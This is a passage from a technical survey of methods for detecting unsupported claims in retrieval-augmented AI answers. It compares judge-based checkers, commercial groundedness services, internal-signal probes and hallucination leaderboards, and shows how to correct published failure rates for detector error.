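### RT4CHART and the errors RAGTruth missed

RT4CHART uses a model judge but has it check every claim in two stages. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with four sentences about a free trial:

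- Only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension.
- Only new users qualify, and they must verify their identity.
- The trial lasts 14 days.
- Users who qualify may request one extension of seven days.

According to one answer, new users who have verified their identity can extend the free trial once, by seven days. This follows from three of the four sentences together, but not from any two neighbouring ones.

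RT4CHART first splits the source into overlapping chunks and judges each claim against each chunk. Chunks normally have 25 sentences, 10 of which also appear in the next chunk. If any chunk contradicts a claim, RT4CHART provisionally labels the claim contradicted. If no chunk contradicts it and at least one supports it, the provisional label is supported. Otherwise, the claim is unsupported. In the example, which uses two-sentence chunks, the claim about the extension is unsupported.

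The judge then rechecks the claim against the full text. If a chunk supported or contradicted the claim, the judge receives that chunk as a hint about where to look, but has to find the evidence again itself. At this stage it combines the three sentences and accepts the extension. A claim that the trial includes priority email support stays unsupported. The whole answer fails if any claim is unsupported or contradicted.

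To test the method, Yu and colleagues re-annotated RAGTruth's test portion. They used a language model to compare 2,675 answers with their labels, and two of the researchers then reviewed the 1,546 answers where the model's output differed from the labels. The new set, RAGTruth-Enhance, has 1.68 times as many faulty answers as the original and 3.1 times as many faulty spans. In 676 of the answers, the original annotators had marked no errors.

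The most common types among the 3,540 added spans were:

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 39% | The source calls Turkey the easiest place from which to enter Syria, and the answer calls it "a common route" for joining a terrorist group |
| Numerical or logical error | 25% | "100 people", made up of 95 passengers and 5 crew, becomes "100 passengers and 5 crew" |
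| Inference stated as fact | 18% | The source discusses what a fraternity would have to prove in court, and the answer says that it can't prove it |
| Interference from training | 8% | "Joe Doe" becomes "John Doe" |

More than half of the added spans were therefore unsupported conclusions. RAGTruth's original annotators had overlooked them despite agreeing on 91.8% of the answers.

Yu and colleagues also used RAGTruth++, for which the company Blue Guardrails re-annotated 408 of the answers, increasing the number of labeled faulty spans from 86 to 865. The results for whole answers follow.

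| Detector | Precision, RAGTruth-Enhance | Recall, RAGTruth-Enhance | Precision, RAGTruth++ | Recall, RAGTruth++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 78% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| Vectara's HHEM | 89% | 61% | 100% | 27% |
| LettuceDetect | 91% | 55% | 92% | 23% |

LettuceDetect's recall had been 78% on the original labels. It fell because the new labels count more answers as faulty, not because the detector got worse. For every 100 answers that were faulty under the original labels, the detector raised about 97 flags, 78 of them correct. With the new labels there are 168 faulty answers, and the published figures imply about 101 flags, 92 of them correct. More of the flags are now correct, but the detector misses most of the newly labelled errors.

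LettuceDetect's 23% recall on RAGTruth++ isn't directly comparable with its original 78%, because RAGTruth++ leaves out the business descriptions, on which LettuceDetect does best. But 23% is still far below its original recall of 75% on questions and 56% on summaries.

The new labels also make GPT-4-turbo's low precision look less serious, because some of its apparent false alarms were probably real errors that the annotators had missed.

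RT4CHART's lead over the other detectors needs some qualification. The same team made RT4CHART and RAGTruth-Enhance, and a language model chose which of the dataset's labels to review, so errors that language models tend to miss may still be unlabelled. On RAGTruth++, which a different team made, the full procedure reached an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o mini given the whole text in a single prompt and 0.42 for Vectara's HHEM. Most of the improvement over HHEM therefore came from using a model judge, and little from the two stages.

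The procedure helped far more with locating errors. Its F1 for finding the exact words was 0.40, compared with 0.08 for the single prompt. That is still low, partly because RT4CHART often marks whole sentences.

Checking the full text after the chunks raised recall on RAGTruth++ from 66% to 72%. Recall also rose on RAGTruth-Enhance, but precision fell and F1 stayed the same. The whole process cost about one cent per answer with GPT-4o mini. Replacing that model with GLM-4.7 raised recall to at least 98% on both sets, but precision on RAGTruth-Enhance fell to 66%, so about a third of the flags were wrong.

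Yu and colleagues acknowledge that RT4CHART can miss changes in certainty, such as "may" becoming "does". It can also flag correct answers when the sources repeat or contradict each other. Organisations that keep old and new versions of a policy together could see many of these false alarms.

### What commercial checks return

Microsoft's groundedness service has a fast mode, which shows only whether it found ungrounded text, and a slower reasoning mode, which explains each problem. Microsoft recommends the fast mode for live applications and the slower one for development. Users can set the service to check medical or general text, and summaries or answers to questions. An optional feature rewrites the ungrounded text. Microsoft has optimised the service for English only.

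The documentation's four worked examples of corrections each replace a wrong detail with the right one from the source. The details are a patient's name, an interest rate, the year of a battle and a version number. The memo contains no correct detail to substitute for a claim like "Rahman is disappointed", so the sensible correction is to delete the claim, but the examples don't show whether the service would do that.

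Developers can also test an assistant with two Microsoft evaluators, Groundedness and Groundedness Pro. According to Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*, Groundedness has a model score the answer from 1 to 5 and give a reason. Groundedness Pro uses the groundedness service and returns "true" only if the documents support everything in the answer. By default, a score of 3 is enough to pass Groundedness, so a pass doesn't mean that the documents support every claim.

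Amazon offers a similar check, which returns a score and a decision on whether to block the answer. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* lists summarising, paraphrasing and answering questions as supported uses, and only the "Standard" tier covers conversations.

Few outside tests of these services exist, and competitors ran several of them. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* used 69 questions from healthcare professionals, official European documents on medicines, and answers from seven recent models. People marked the unsupported text in the 483 answers.

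| Detector | Result for whole answers | Result for the exact text |
|---|---|---|
| Six outside detectors | Accuracy of 53.6% (Vectara) to 62.3% (AWS) | F1 of 22% to 24% (Microsoft, Google and MiniCheck) |
| Blue Guardrails' own | Accuracy of 94.4% | F1 of 92.3% |

Flagging every answer would have given an accuracy of about 45%, so flagging none would have given about 55%, slightly more than Vectara's result. This is partly because Blue Guardrails set the thresholds for some tools to maximise F1 instead of accuracy. Microsoft's service couldn't accept documents longer than 55,000 characters, so its result covers only 294 answers.

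Blue Guardrails' lead over the other detectors is open to doubt because the company sells one of the detectors and designed the test, and its tool may follow the same standard of support as its annotators. The other detectors' low scores are more credible because they fit other evidence. In a test by Shelf, which sells knowledge-management software, Microsoft's service had a precision of 73% and a recall of 35%. Yu and colleagues found that HHEM missed 39% of the faulty answers in one set and 73% in the other. Four of these researchers were from universities and one was from the company Genesys, which helped fund the work.

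These results mean that a clean result from a commercial check is weak evidence that an answer is grounded. A flag is more informative, since between 73% and 100% of flags were correct in the tests by Shelf and by Yu and colleagues.

### Speculation, wrong dates and unsupported conclusions

A developer worried about speculation needs results for that kind of failure, but none seem to exist. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index*, another vendor comparison, sorts its test cases into errors about entities, predicates, circumstances and references such as pronouns. The new version of LettuceDetect labels errors as "temporal", "numerical" or "subjective", among other types. Neither scheme has a category for guesses about people or about a document's purpose.

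RAGTruth's "subtle baseless" type is the closest to speculation, since it includes inferred sentiments. Niu and colleagues found that detectors caught a smaller share of subtle errors than of evident ones. This suggests they would also miss a guess such as "Rahman is disappointed" more often than an invented budget, but the type mixes speculation with other inferences. Microsoft's attribute evaluator checks only for guesses about feelings and protected traits.

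The table gives some idea of each method's strengths on the three kinds of failure. Its entries are inferences from how the methods work, because no measurements are available.

| Method | Speculation | Wrong dates | Unsupported conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifiers | Should return "neutral" for a guess, which helps only if the detector counts "neutral" as a fault | Can spot 1065 against 1066, but do no calendar arithmetic | Struggle when the evidence is in several sentences |
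| MiniCheck and HHEM | Can reject a sentence because of a guess, but don't show which words are at fault | Same limits as entailment classifiers | MiniCheck's training covers combined evidence, but a score gives no reason |
| LettuceDetect | Can mark "Mr" or "disappointed" alone | Can mark a date, but can't explain what it should be | Can mark "because", but not a missing "Dr Lee says" |
| Model judges | May accept a plausible guess unless the instructions forbid it | Can work out "next Friday" if they receive the memo's date | Can explain a faulty inference, but may overlook a change from "may" to "does" |

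Ordinary calendar code is a better choice than any of these methods for checking dates. The evidence on checking conclusions is better than the evidence on speculation, but it is not encouraging. Generalisations and inferences stated as fact made up 56% of the errors that Yu and colleagues added to RAGTruth, and the model judges that Ramnath and colleagues tested were close to guessing on exaggerations and other changes of meaning. Asking a judge separate questions may help, as it did for Ferracane and colleagues. For example, the judge could be asked "Does the memo give a reason for the trial ending?" instead of whether the whole summary is grounded.

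A developer could test how well a detector finds speculation by using the method that Kovács and colleagues used to create training data. A program would take a hundred correct summaries, add one guess to each, such as a feeling, a job or an intended audience, and record where it added the guess. The share of these guesses that the detector finds would be its recall on planted speculation, and the share of unaltered summaries that it flags would be its false alarm rate.

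## Detecting unsupported text from signals inside a model

The checkers described so far use only the documents and the answer. Other detectors use a model's internal calculations, on the theory that these differ between a sentence taken from the document and one the model supplied itself. A hidden state is the list of activations that a model calculates for one token at one layer. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into that calculation, with a weight for each earlier token. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, like those Chen and colleagues used to predict a user's age or gender.

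Most studies of these detectors report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported sentence gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen supported one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a developer still has to choose the score at which the detector flags a sentence.

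### Removing the documents

The simplest method needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens. Bouke calls it context sensitivity, and it works in three steps:

1. A scoring model receives the question, the documents and the finished answer, and calculates the probability of every token in the answer.
2. It repeats the calculation without the documents.
3. For each sentence, a program averages the change over the tokens:

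gap = average of [log p(token | with documents) − log p(token | without documents)]

A small gap means the documents made little difference to the sentence, which counts as suspicious. Suppose an answer about Rahman's memo contains the sentences "Two clinics asked to leave" and "Most clinics are unhappy". Here are invented probabilities, with each word counted as one token.

| Word | With the memo | Without the memo | Difference in logs |
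|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| clinics | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 |
| asked | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.30 |
| to | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| leave | 0.80 | 0.04 | 3.00 |
| **Gap for the supported sentence** | | | **2.07** |
| Most | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| clinics | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| are | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| unhappy | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| **Gap for the unsupported sentence** | | | **0.69** |

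On average, the memo makes the words of the supported sentence about eight times as likely, and those of the unsupported sentence only twice as likely. A threshold of 1 would correctly flag the unsupported sentence. But half of that sentence's gap comes from "clinics", which the memo makes more likely whatever the sentence claims. An invented sentence that uses enough of the memo's words could therefore pass, and Bouke lists this among the method's failures.

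Bouke tested the method on 600 answers from RAGTruth, half of which contained errors, using six scoring models that had not written any of the answers. The method's AUROC ranged from 0.717 to 0.745, compared with 0.597 to 0.666 for perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a single condition.

With the largest scoring model, scoring each sentence by its own gap gave an AUROC of 0.745, compared with 0.690 when every sentence got the average gap for its answer. The lowest sentence gap was also better than the average for detecting whether a whole answer contained an error (0.814 versus 0.736).

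Bouke also removed the documents one chunk at a time to find the chunk that mattered most to each sentence. Three annotators checked the results for 120 supported sentences. The selected chunk fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%. This is good enough to show a reviewer where to start reading, but not to serve as a citation.

### Comparison with trained checkers

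Bouke ran several other checkers on the same sentences. The table shows the AUROC for the best version of each on RAGTruth, TofuEval (summaries of council meetings) and RAGBench (short answers to questions).

| Detector | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap and other features, with a small trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
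| Entailment classifier | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Model judge with 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

MiniCheck and the model judge were clearly better on RAGTruth and on meeting summaries. On short answers only the judge stood out.

One argument for context sensitivity is that it can take little computation. With the smallest scoring model, the method needed about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation and had an AUROC of 0.717. But MiniCheck needed only about 1.7 times as much computation as that version, and about a twenty-fifth as much as the version with an AUROC of 0.773. So a developer who can use MiniCheck saves little computation by choosing context sensitivity instead.

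The gap's remaining advantage is that it requires no labelled training data. That could matter for languages or kinds of document that trained checkers handle badly, but all three of Bouke's collections are in English. Combining the methods helped the weaker checkers, raising the entailment classifier's score on RAGTruth from 0.721 to 0.793. It did not improve the judge or the version of MiniCheck that reads the full document.

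### Separating copying from recall

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to measure separately how much a model uses the document and how much it uses what it learned in training. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, which researchers associate with stored knowledge. ReDeEP calculates two scores for each token of the answer:

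1. For selected heads that tend to copy information, it takes the tenth of the document's tokens with the highest attention weights and averages their final hidden states. The external context score, E, is the similarity between that average and the hidden state of the new token.
2. For selected feed-forward networks in later layers, it converts the hidden state before and after the network into next-token probabilities. The parametric knowledge score, P, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two, so it is high when the network changes the prediction a lot.
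3. It combines them, with positive weights α and β:

suspicion = α × (sum of P over the selected networks) − β × (sum of E over the selected heads)

The score for an answer is the average over its tokens. On RAGTruth, AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 for three Llama models and two versions of the method. (The other version compares chunks of text instead of single tokens.)

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones. When Sun and colleagues disturbed the selected heads and networks, the probability of truthful answers changed more than when they disturbed other components. This is evidence that the selected components matter for truthful answers, but the experiment didn't test whether they caused the hallucinated ones. The heads most closely linked to hallucination were often copying heads, though the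 correlations were moderate, at 0.41 and 0.46.

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, object that the heads and layers have to be chosen again for each model and dataset. Their method uses every layer. It measures reliance on the context by swapping the real documents for random ones, and reliance on memory by how late in the layers the model's prediction settles. On RAGTruth, LUMINA scored 0.01 to 0.05 higher than ReDeEP for three models and slightly lower for a fourth. The gains were much larger on HalluRAG, another collection, where LUMINA scored between 0.92 and 0.99. But for one of the three models tested there, LUMINA's internal signals added very little, since it scored 0.92 and a simple measure of the model's uncertainty scored 0.91.

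A more elaborate approach traces each fragment of an answer back to the fragments that contributed most to it. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by working backwards through the model's calculations, then gives the fragment and its sources to a small classifier. The paper reports that unsupported fragments depended more on the answer's own earlier text and less on the documents. The method's F1 scores were 77% and 82% on RAGTruth answers by two Llama models, but these figures appear to measure how well it recognises sound answers rather than faulty ones. It is also slow because it repeats the tracing for every token.

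### Attention in clinical summaries

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, used attention weights to check summaries of 1,662 conversations between doctors and patients and 1,603 radiology reports. For each token t in the summary, they average the attention weights over all layers and heads, which gives one weight a(i) for every source token i. They then add up the weights within each source sentence S and keep the largest total:

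c(t) = max over source sentences S of [sum of a(i) for the tokens i in S]

The value of c is high when the model's attention is concentrated on one sentence and low when it is spread out. A low value might mean that no sentence supports the token. The score for a summary sentence combines the values of c for its tokens, for example by averaging them.

| Model that wrote the summaries | AUROC, attention | AUROC, text similarity |
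|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, trained on medical material | 0.767 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-8B, a general model | 0.586 | 0.697 |

An unsupported sentence was scored as more suspicious than a supported one about 77 times in 100 with HuatuoGPT and about 59 times in 100 with Qwen3. The researchers got the Qwen3 result by picking the best of six ways to combine the token scores. Simple averaging gave about 52 times in 100. The text similarity column comes from a small separate model that compares each summary sentence with its closest match in the source. Attention was no better than text similarity for one model and clearly worse for the other.

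Yan and colleagues suggest that medical training makes attention easier to interpret. Comparing two models can't establish that, especially since HuatuoGPT and Qwen3 also come from different generations of the Qwen family.

The labels are also uncertain because a model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decided which sentences the source supported. The researchers manually inspected a random sample of 100. The AUROC therefore measures agreement with the judge, including any mistakes it made about clinical language.

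They also tried withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of HuatuoGPT's output for a clinician to review. The share of fully supported sentences rose from 61.7% before withholding to 72.6% in the remaining output. These figures imply that about 18% of the withheld sentences were fully supported and more than a quarter of the remaining ones were not, so a clinician couldn't safely skip the remaining sentences.

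### Reading the hidden states of a second model

ReDeEP and the clinical method both use internal signals from the model that wrote the answer. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) instead give the documents, the question and the finished answer to another model, which they call the observer. The observer processes this text once, without generating any text of its own.

The program takes the observer's hidden states from a middle layer, for the tokens of the answer only, and averages them. It then rescales the result and compresses it to a list x of 512 numbers. A linear probe gives the probability that the answer contains unsupported text:

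P(unsupported) = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 labelled answers from RAGTruth and tested it on another 2,700.

| Detector | AUROC for whole answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, asked for a verdict | 0.661 |
| MiniCheck | 0.663 |
| LettuceDetect, larger version | 0.864 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 |
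| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B, averaged with LettuceDetect | 0.924 |

A probe using the small model's hidden states did far better than the same model did when prompted for a verdict. But the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the verdict came from a single untuned prompt. LettuceDetect is a fairer comparison because it was also trained on RAGTruth's labels, and the best probe scored 0.030 higher than it did. MiniCheck probably scored low because it was built to check single sentences and apparently received whole answers here. It scored 0.831 in Bouke's test, which used single sentences.

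Pooling answers from six writing models also raises the figures, because some make many more errors than others. When Rathmayr and colleagues scored each model's answers separately, the best probe averaged 0.857. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which made errors in about a tenth of their answers, the probe's F1 at the default threshold was only about 0.40. A developer whose assistant rarely makes mistakes would have to set a new threshold.

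The probe may also depend on RAGTruth's definition of an error. Yu and colleagues found that the original annotators had missed many unsupported generalisations and inferences, so a probe trained on those labels learns to treat some of them as supported. On HaluEval, another dataset, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. Even the higher scores may overstate the probes' accuracy, because HaluEval's errors come from models told to make them. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66% to 69% on errors that models had made naturally.

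An earlier detector of this kind had similar trouble with new data. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) combined 18 kinds of measurement, most of them from inside a reading model. Its AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.814 and 0.837 for seven reading models of very different sizes. On the ten collections used to test MiniCheck, which the detector had not seen in training, its balanced accuracy was five to eight points below MiniCheck's. Singh and colleagues attribute this to document length, since they had cut their training documents to 1,200 characters and the new ones averaged about 3,000.

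### Known facts, wrong dates and closed models

A supported sentence can look suspicious because the model had already learned the fact in training, as with a leaflet that correctly gives 1066. This is a likely reason context sensitivity did poorly on short answers, although Bouke also had to cut some of the longest documents in that collection. Bouke therefore limits the method to summaries and other text built from the documents. A scoring model that has memorized fewer facts might also help, but Bouke tested only one scoring model on the short answers. Grounding probes partly avoid this problem because they are trained on human labels of support instead of measuring the documents' influence directly.

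Wrong dates can cause the opposite problem. If the memo's "03/04/2026" means 3 April, the answer "due on 4 March" is wrong but still depends heavily on the memo, since a model without it would be unlikely to produce that day. The gap would be large, so the swapped date would pass. A date from the model's memory is easier to catch. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a document that lists Google's founding year as 2001 and an answer that gives it as 1998. Because 1998 is correct, removing the document should make that answer more likely, and the gap would be negative.

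On RAGTruth, Bouke's trained version detected contradictions (0.777) about as well as unsupported additions (0.770). This is encouraging, but Bouke reports no separate result for dates, and the average could hide poor detection of dates the model misread from the document. Comparing dates with calendar code avoids this problem.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal signals mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. When a false answer came from a strong learned association, the detectors' AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.69 for a Llama model. This matters less for a document-based assistant, because anything recalled from training and absent from the documents is ungrounded even if it is true. But when the documents contain the same fact, signs of recall no longer show that the answer is ungrounded.

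Many companies don't release their models' weights, so outsiders can't read the hidden states or attention of the model that wrote an answer. Bouke's method, grounding probes and LUMINA can all use an open model instead. When Rathmayr and colleagues left answers written by one model out of the training data, the probe's AUROC on that model's answers changed by at most about 0.02.

A second model's hidden states can contain evidence about whether the documents support a sentence, but they can't show whether the first model copied that sentence from the documents or recalled it from training. A grounding probe is therefore closer to MiniCheck than to ReDeEP, because it checks the finished text rather than the process that produced it.

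## How often current models fail, and what the figures mean

Public leaderboards publish a failure rate for each model, measured by running detectors over its answers. The rates for the same model can differ several-fold. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on about 7% of its answers on one leaderboard and 26% on another, and Hagar and colleagues found hallucinations in 40% of its answers about TikTok. These results date from 2025, so newer models may do better or worse.

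### Vectara's leaderboard

By August 2025, the lowest rates on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* were 0.6% to 0.8%. The leaderboard then used 1,000 articles with a median length of only about 217 words. Vectara relaunched it with harder material in November 2025 because the best models had bunched at the top.

The new version has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects from sport to medicine and law. About half are straightforward, such as a news article about panic attacks, and the rest are complex, such as a manual explaining which pins on a chip control how a device starts up. Each model summarises the articles under Vectara's rule against inference, and a commercial version of HHEM marks each summary as hallucinated or not.

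hallucination rate = summaries marked as hallucinated / articles the model summarised

At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, among models that summarised at least 95% of the articles. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were consistently higher for complex articles and generally rose with length.

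With so many articles, chance could shift Gemini 3 Pro's rate by only about 0.8 percentage points either way, but mistakes by the detector could shift it much further.

### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding tests longer answers. Each of its 1,719 tasks consists of a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request written by a person, and an instruction to answer only from the document. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe the second version, which keeps the tasks but changes the judges. It has two stages:

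1. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each decide whether the answer is grounded. A single ungrounded claim is enough to fail it.
2. The same models decide whether the answer properly addresses the request. If it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate even if every word is grounded.

The second stage stops a model from scoring well by writing almost nothing. In one example, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and the answer fails because it mentions only that wind energy is renewable, clean and has "some challenges".

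The scores from December 2025 are averages across the two judges, so higher is better.

| Model | Grounded and responsive answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

Scores were much higher on the first version of the benchmark. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly 14 points above the final model's score on the second version. The preview may have differed from the final model, but the new judges probably explain most of the drop.

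Cheng and colleagues tested possible judges against human ratings of 320 answers. Their published precision and recall imply that people rated 252 answers as grounded and 68 as ungrounded, and that the judges did as follows.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers flagged, out of 68 | Grounded answers flagged, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, first version | 20 | 29 |
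| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second version | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5, second version | 46 | 69 |

On average, the old judges passed 86% of these answers and the new ones 70%, while human raters passed 79%, so the old scores were probably too high and the new ones too low. The new judges find far more errors, but fewer than half of their flags agree with the human ratings. Some of the disputed flags may be correct, since the human annotators of RAGTruth also missed many errors.

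### FaithJudge's rates

FaithJudge gives its judge other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. Its leaderboard combines the FaithBench articles with tasks from RAGTruth. Tamber and colleagues published the rates of faulty answers for twelve models, ranging from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5 72B. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 6.65%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 511 answers, in which the two Gemini models would differ by only two faulty answers.

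Tamber and colleagues kept a RAGTruth task only if at least one earlier model had made an error on it, so the rates are for fairly difficult material. FaithJudge's ranking of models is closer to the human ranking than that of Vectara's old leaderboard. The ten models in FaithBench form 45 pairs, of which FaithJudge ordered 6 differently from the human ranking, compared with 16 for the old leaderboard.

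One of the summaries the judge failed was Grok 3's account of an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant. The source called the chemical "reportedly carcinogenic", and the summary dropped "reportedly". The source also said there were "no reports" of casualties or leaks from an earlier explosion, and the summary said there were none. The judge was right that both changes lose attribution. Its third objection was that the summary described the plant as "relocated from Xiamen", when the city was only its planned site. This objection is debatable because the source itself uses the word "relocate".

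### The audits of news assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to heise online's *European Broadcasting Union*, the assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases.

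The study expanded one the BBC published in February 2025. The EBU (2025) concluded that the problem wasn't specific to one language, market or assistant. It was looking for ways to repeat the test regularly.

The EBU's 45% isn't comparable with a leaderboard's rate. The assistants had no fixed document to work from, so a bad answer could come from the search, an unreliable source or the model. The EBU counts sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies, so an accurate answer can still be counted as a failure. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how assistants use their work. But trained journalists checked the answers, and the questions were closer to ordinary use than a leaderboard's tasks.

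### Why one model gets several rates

The table shows failure rates for models that appear in more than one test. For FACTS, the rate is 100% minus the score.

| Model | Vectara, old version | Vectara, November 2025 | FaithJudge | FACTS, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | – | 15.9% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | Over 10% | 9.8% (a later release) | – |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 11.9% | 54.4% |
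| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 6.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 13.6% | – | 31.0% |

Document length probably explains part of the difference. Vectara's new prompt lets a summary run to 20% of the article's length, which is 2,000 words for a 10,000-word article. Most articles in the old version were far shorter than that. Longer summaries contain more claims, and one bad claim should fail the whole summary. But Vectara also introduced harder subjects, a new prompt and a different version of its detector.

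Reported failure rates also depend on how strictly each benchmark defines support. Vectara's prompt forbids inferences that many readers would accept, while FaithJudge passed most summaries whose only additions were harmless and true. FACTS exempts statements that don't need grounding, but its judges flag many answers that people accept.

Refusals can change a model's error rate even if the model writes just as carefully. Suppose a model would make errors in 100 of 1,000 summaries, 60 of them among the 200 hardest articles. If it refuses those 200, Vectara's formula gives 40 / 800, or 5%, instead of 10%. This is why Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised. If FACTS treated the refusals as failures to address the request, the same model would fail on 240 of the 1,000 articles (200 refusals and 40 errors), or 24%. FaithJudge also counts an invalid response as a hallucination.

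Companies with an interest in the results built all three leaderboards. Vectara sells its detector and a tool for correcting hallucinations. Google makes FACTS, one of its judges and the model at the top of the grounding table. Cheng and colleagues use two judges because models tend to favour their own output, but both judges come from companies whose models are being scored. This bias can't fully explain the ranking, since OpenAI's o3 came close to last. Tamber and colleagues published results unfavourable to Vectara's detector, although some of them worked at the company. They also used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge a set of models that included itself, and it came second, behind o3-mini.

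### Correcting a rate for detector error

A published rate is the share of answers that a detector flagged, which can differ from the share that were faulty. The correction needs two properties of the detector. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of faulty answers that it flags (another name for recall). Its specificity, Sp, is the share of sound answers that it passes. If r is the true share of faulty answers, the flagged share, q, is

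q = Se × r + (1 − Sp) × (1 − r)

The first part is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms. Solving for r gives

r = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 13% of a model's answers as ungrounded. The true rate of ungrounded answers is then (0.13 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.75, or about 10.7%.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. If 5% of 2,000 answers are faulty, this detector handles them as follows:

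| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 80 |
| Sound | 1,900 | 95 |
| Total | 2,000 | 175 |

Only 80 of the 175 flags, or 46%, are correct. The observed rate is 8.75%, well above the true 5%. With these values, the misses and false alarms cancel out at a true rate of 20%. The detector overstates the rate below that point and understates it above.

This detector would report a 5% error rate even for a model that made no errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 3.3% therefore implies that HHEM has a specificity of at least about 96.7% on that model's summaries. False alarms are rare there, so missed errors may be the larger problem. Yu and colleagues found that HHEM caught 61% of the faulty answers in one collection and 27% in another. Correcting for a detector's mistakes can therefore raise a published rate as well as lower it. If HHEM raised no false alarms, Gemini 3 Pro's published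 13.6% would mean a true rate of 22% using the first figure and 50% using the second. Neither number is an estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, because those collections contain different texts and the leaderboard's version of HHEM may be better.

Correcting a model's measured failure rate with a detector's accuracy on another dataset can give impossible results. On FaithBench, FaithJudge had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 87%. Using those values to correct Gemini 2.5 Flash's measured rate of 6.26% gives an estimated true rate of about −10%. FaithBench's cases are deliberately difficult, so FaithJudge presumably raises fewer false alarms on the rest of its leaderboard.

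A developer can avoid the problem by having people check samples of the assistant's own answers, both those the detector flagged and those it passed. Suppose the detector flags 130 of 1,000 answers. People check 100 of the flagged answers and find that 65 are faulty, then check 200 of the passed answers and find that 5 are. The estimated true failure rate is 0.13 × 0.65 + 0.87 × 0.025, or 10.6%. Without the sample of passed answers, the developer couldn't estimate how many faulty answers the detector missed.

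### Reasoning models and harmless additions

In early 2025, reasoning models seemed worse at keeping to a source text. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* compares four pairs of models on the old leaderboard.

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: 3.9% | R1: 14.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 1.5% | o1: 2.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 1.3% | Its "thinking" version: 1.8% |
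| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 32B: 3.0% | QwQ 32B: 16.1% |

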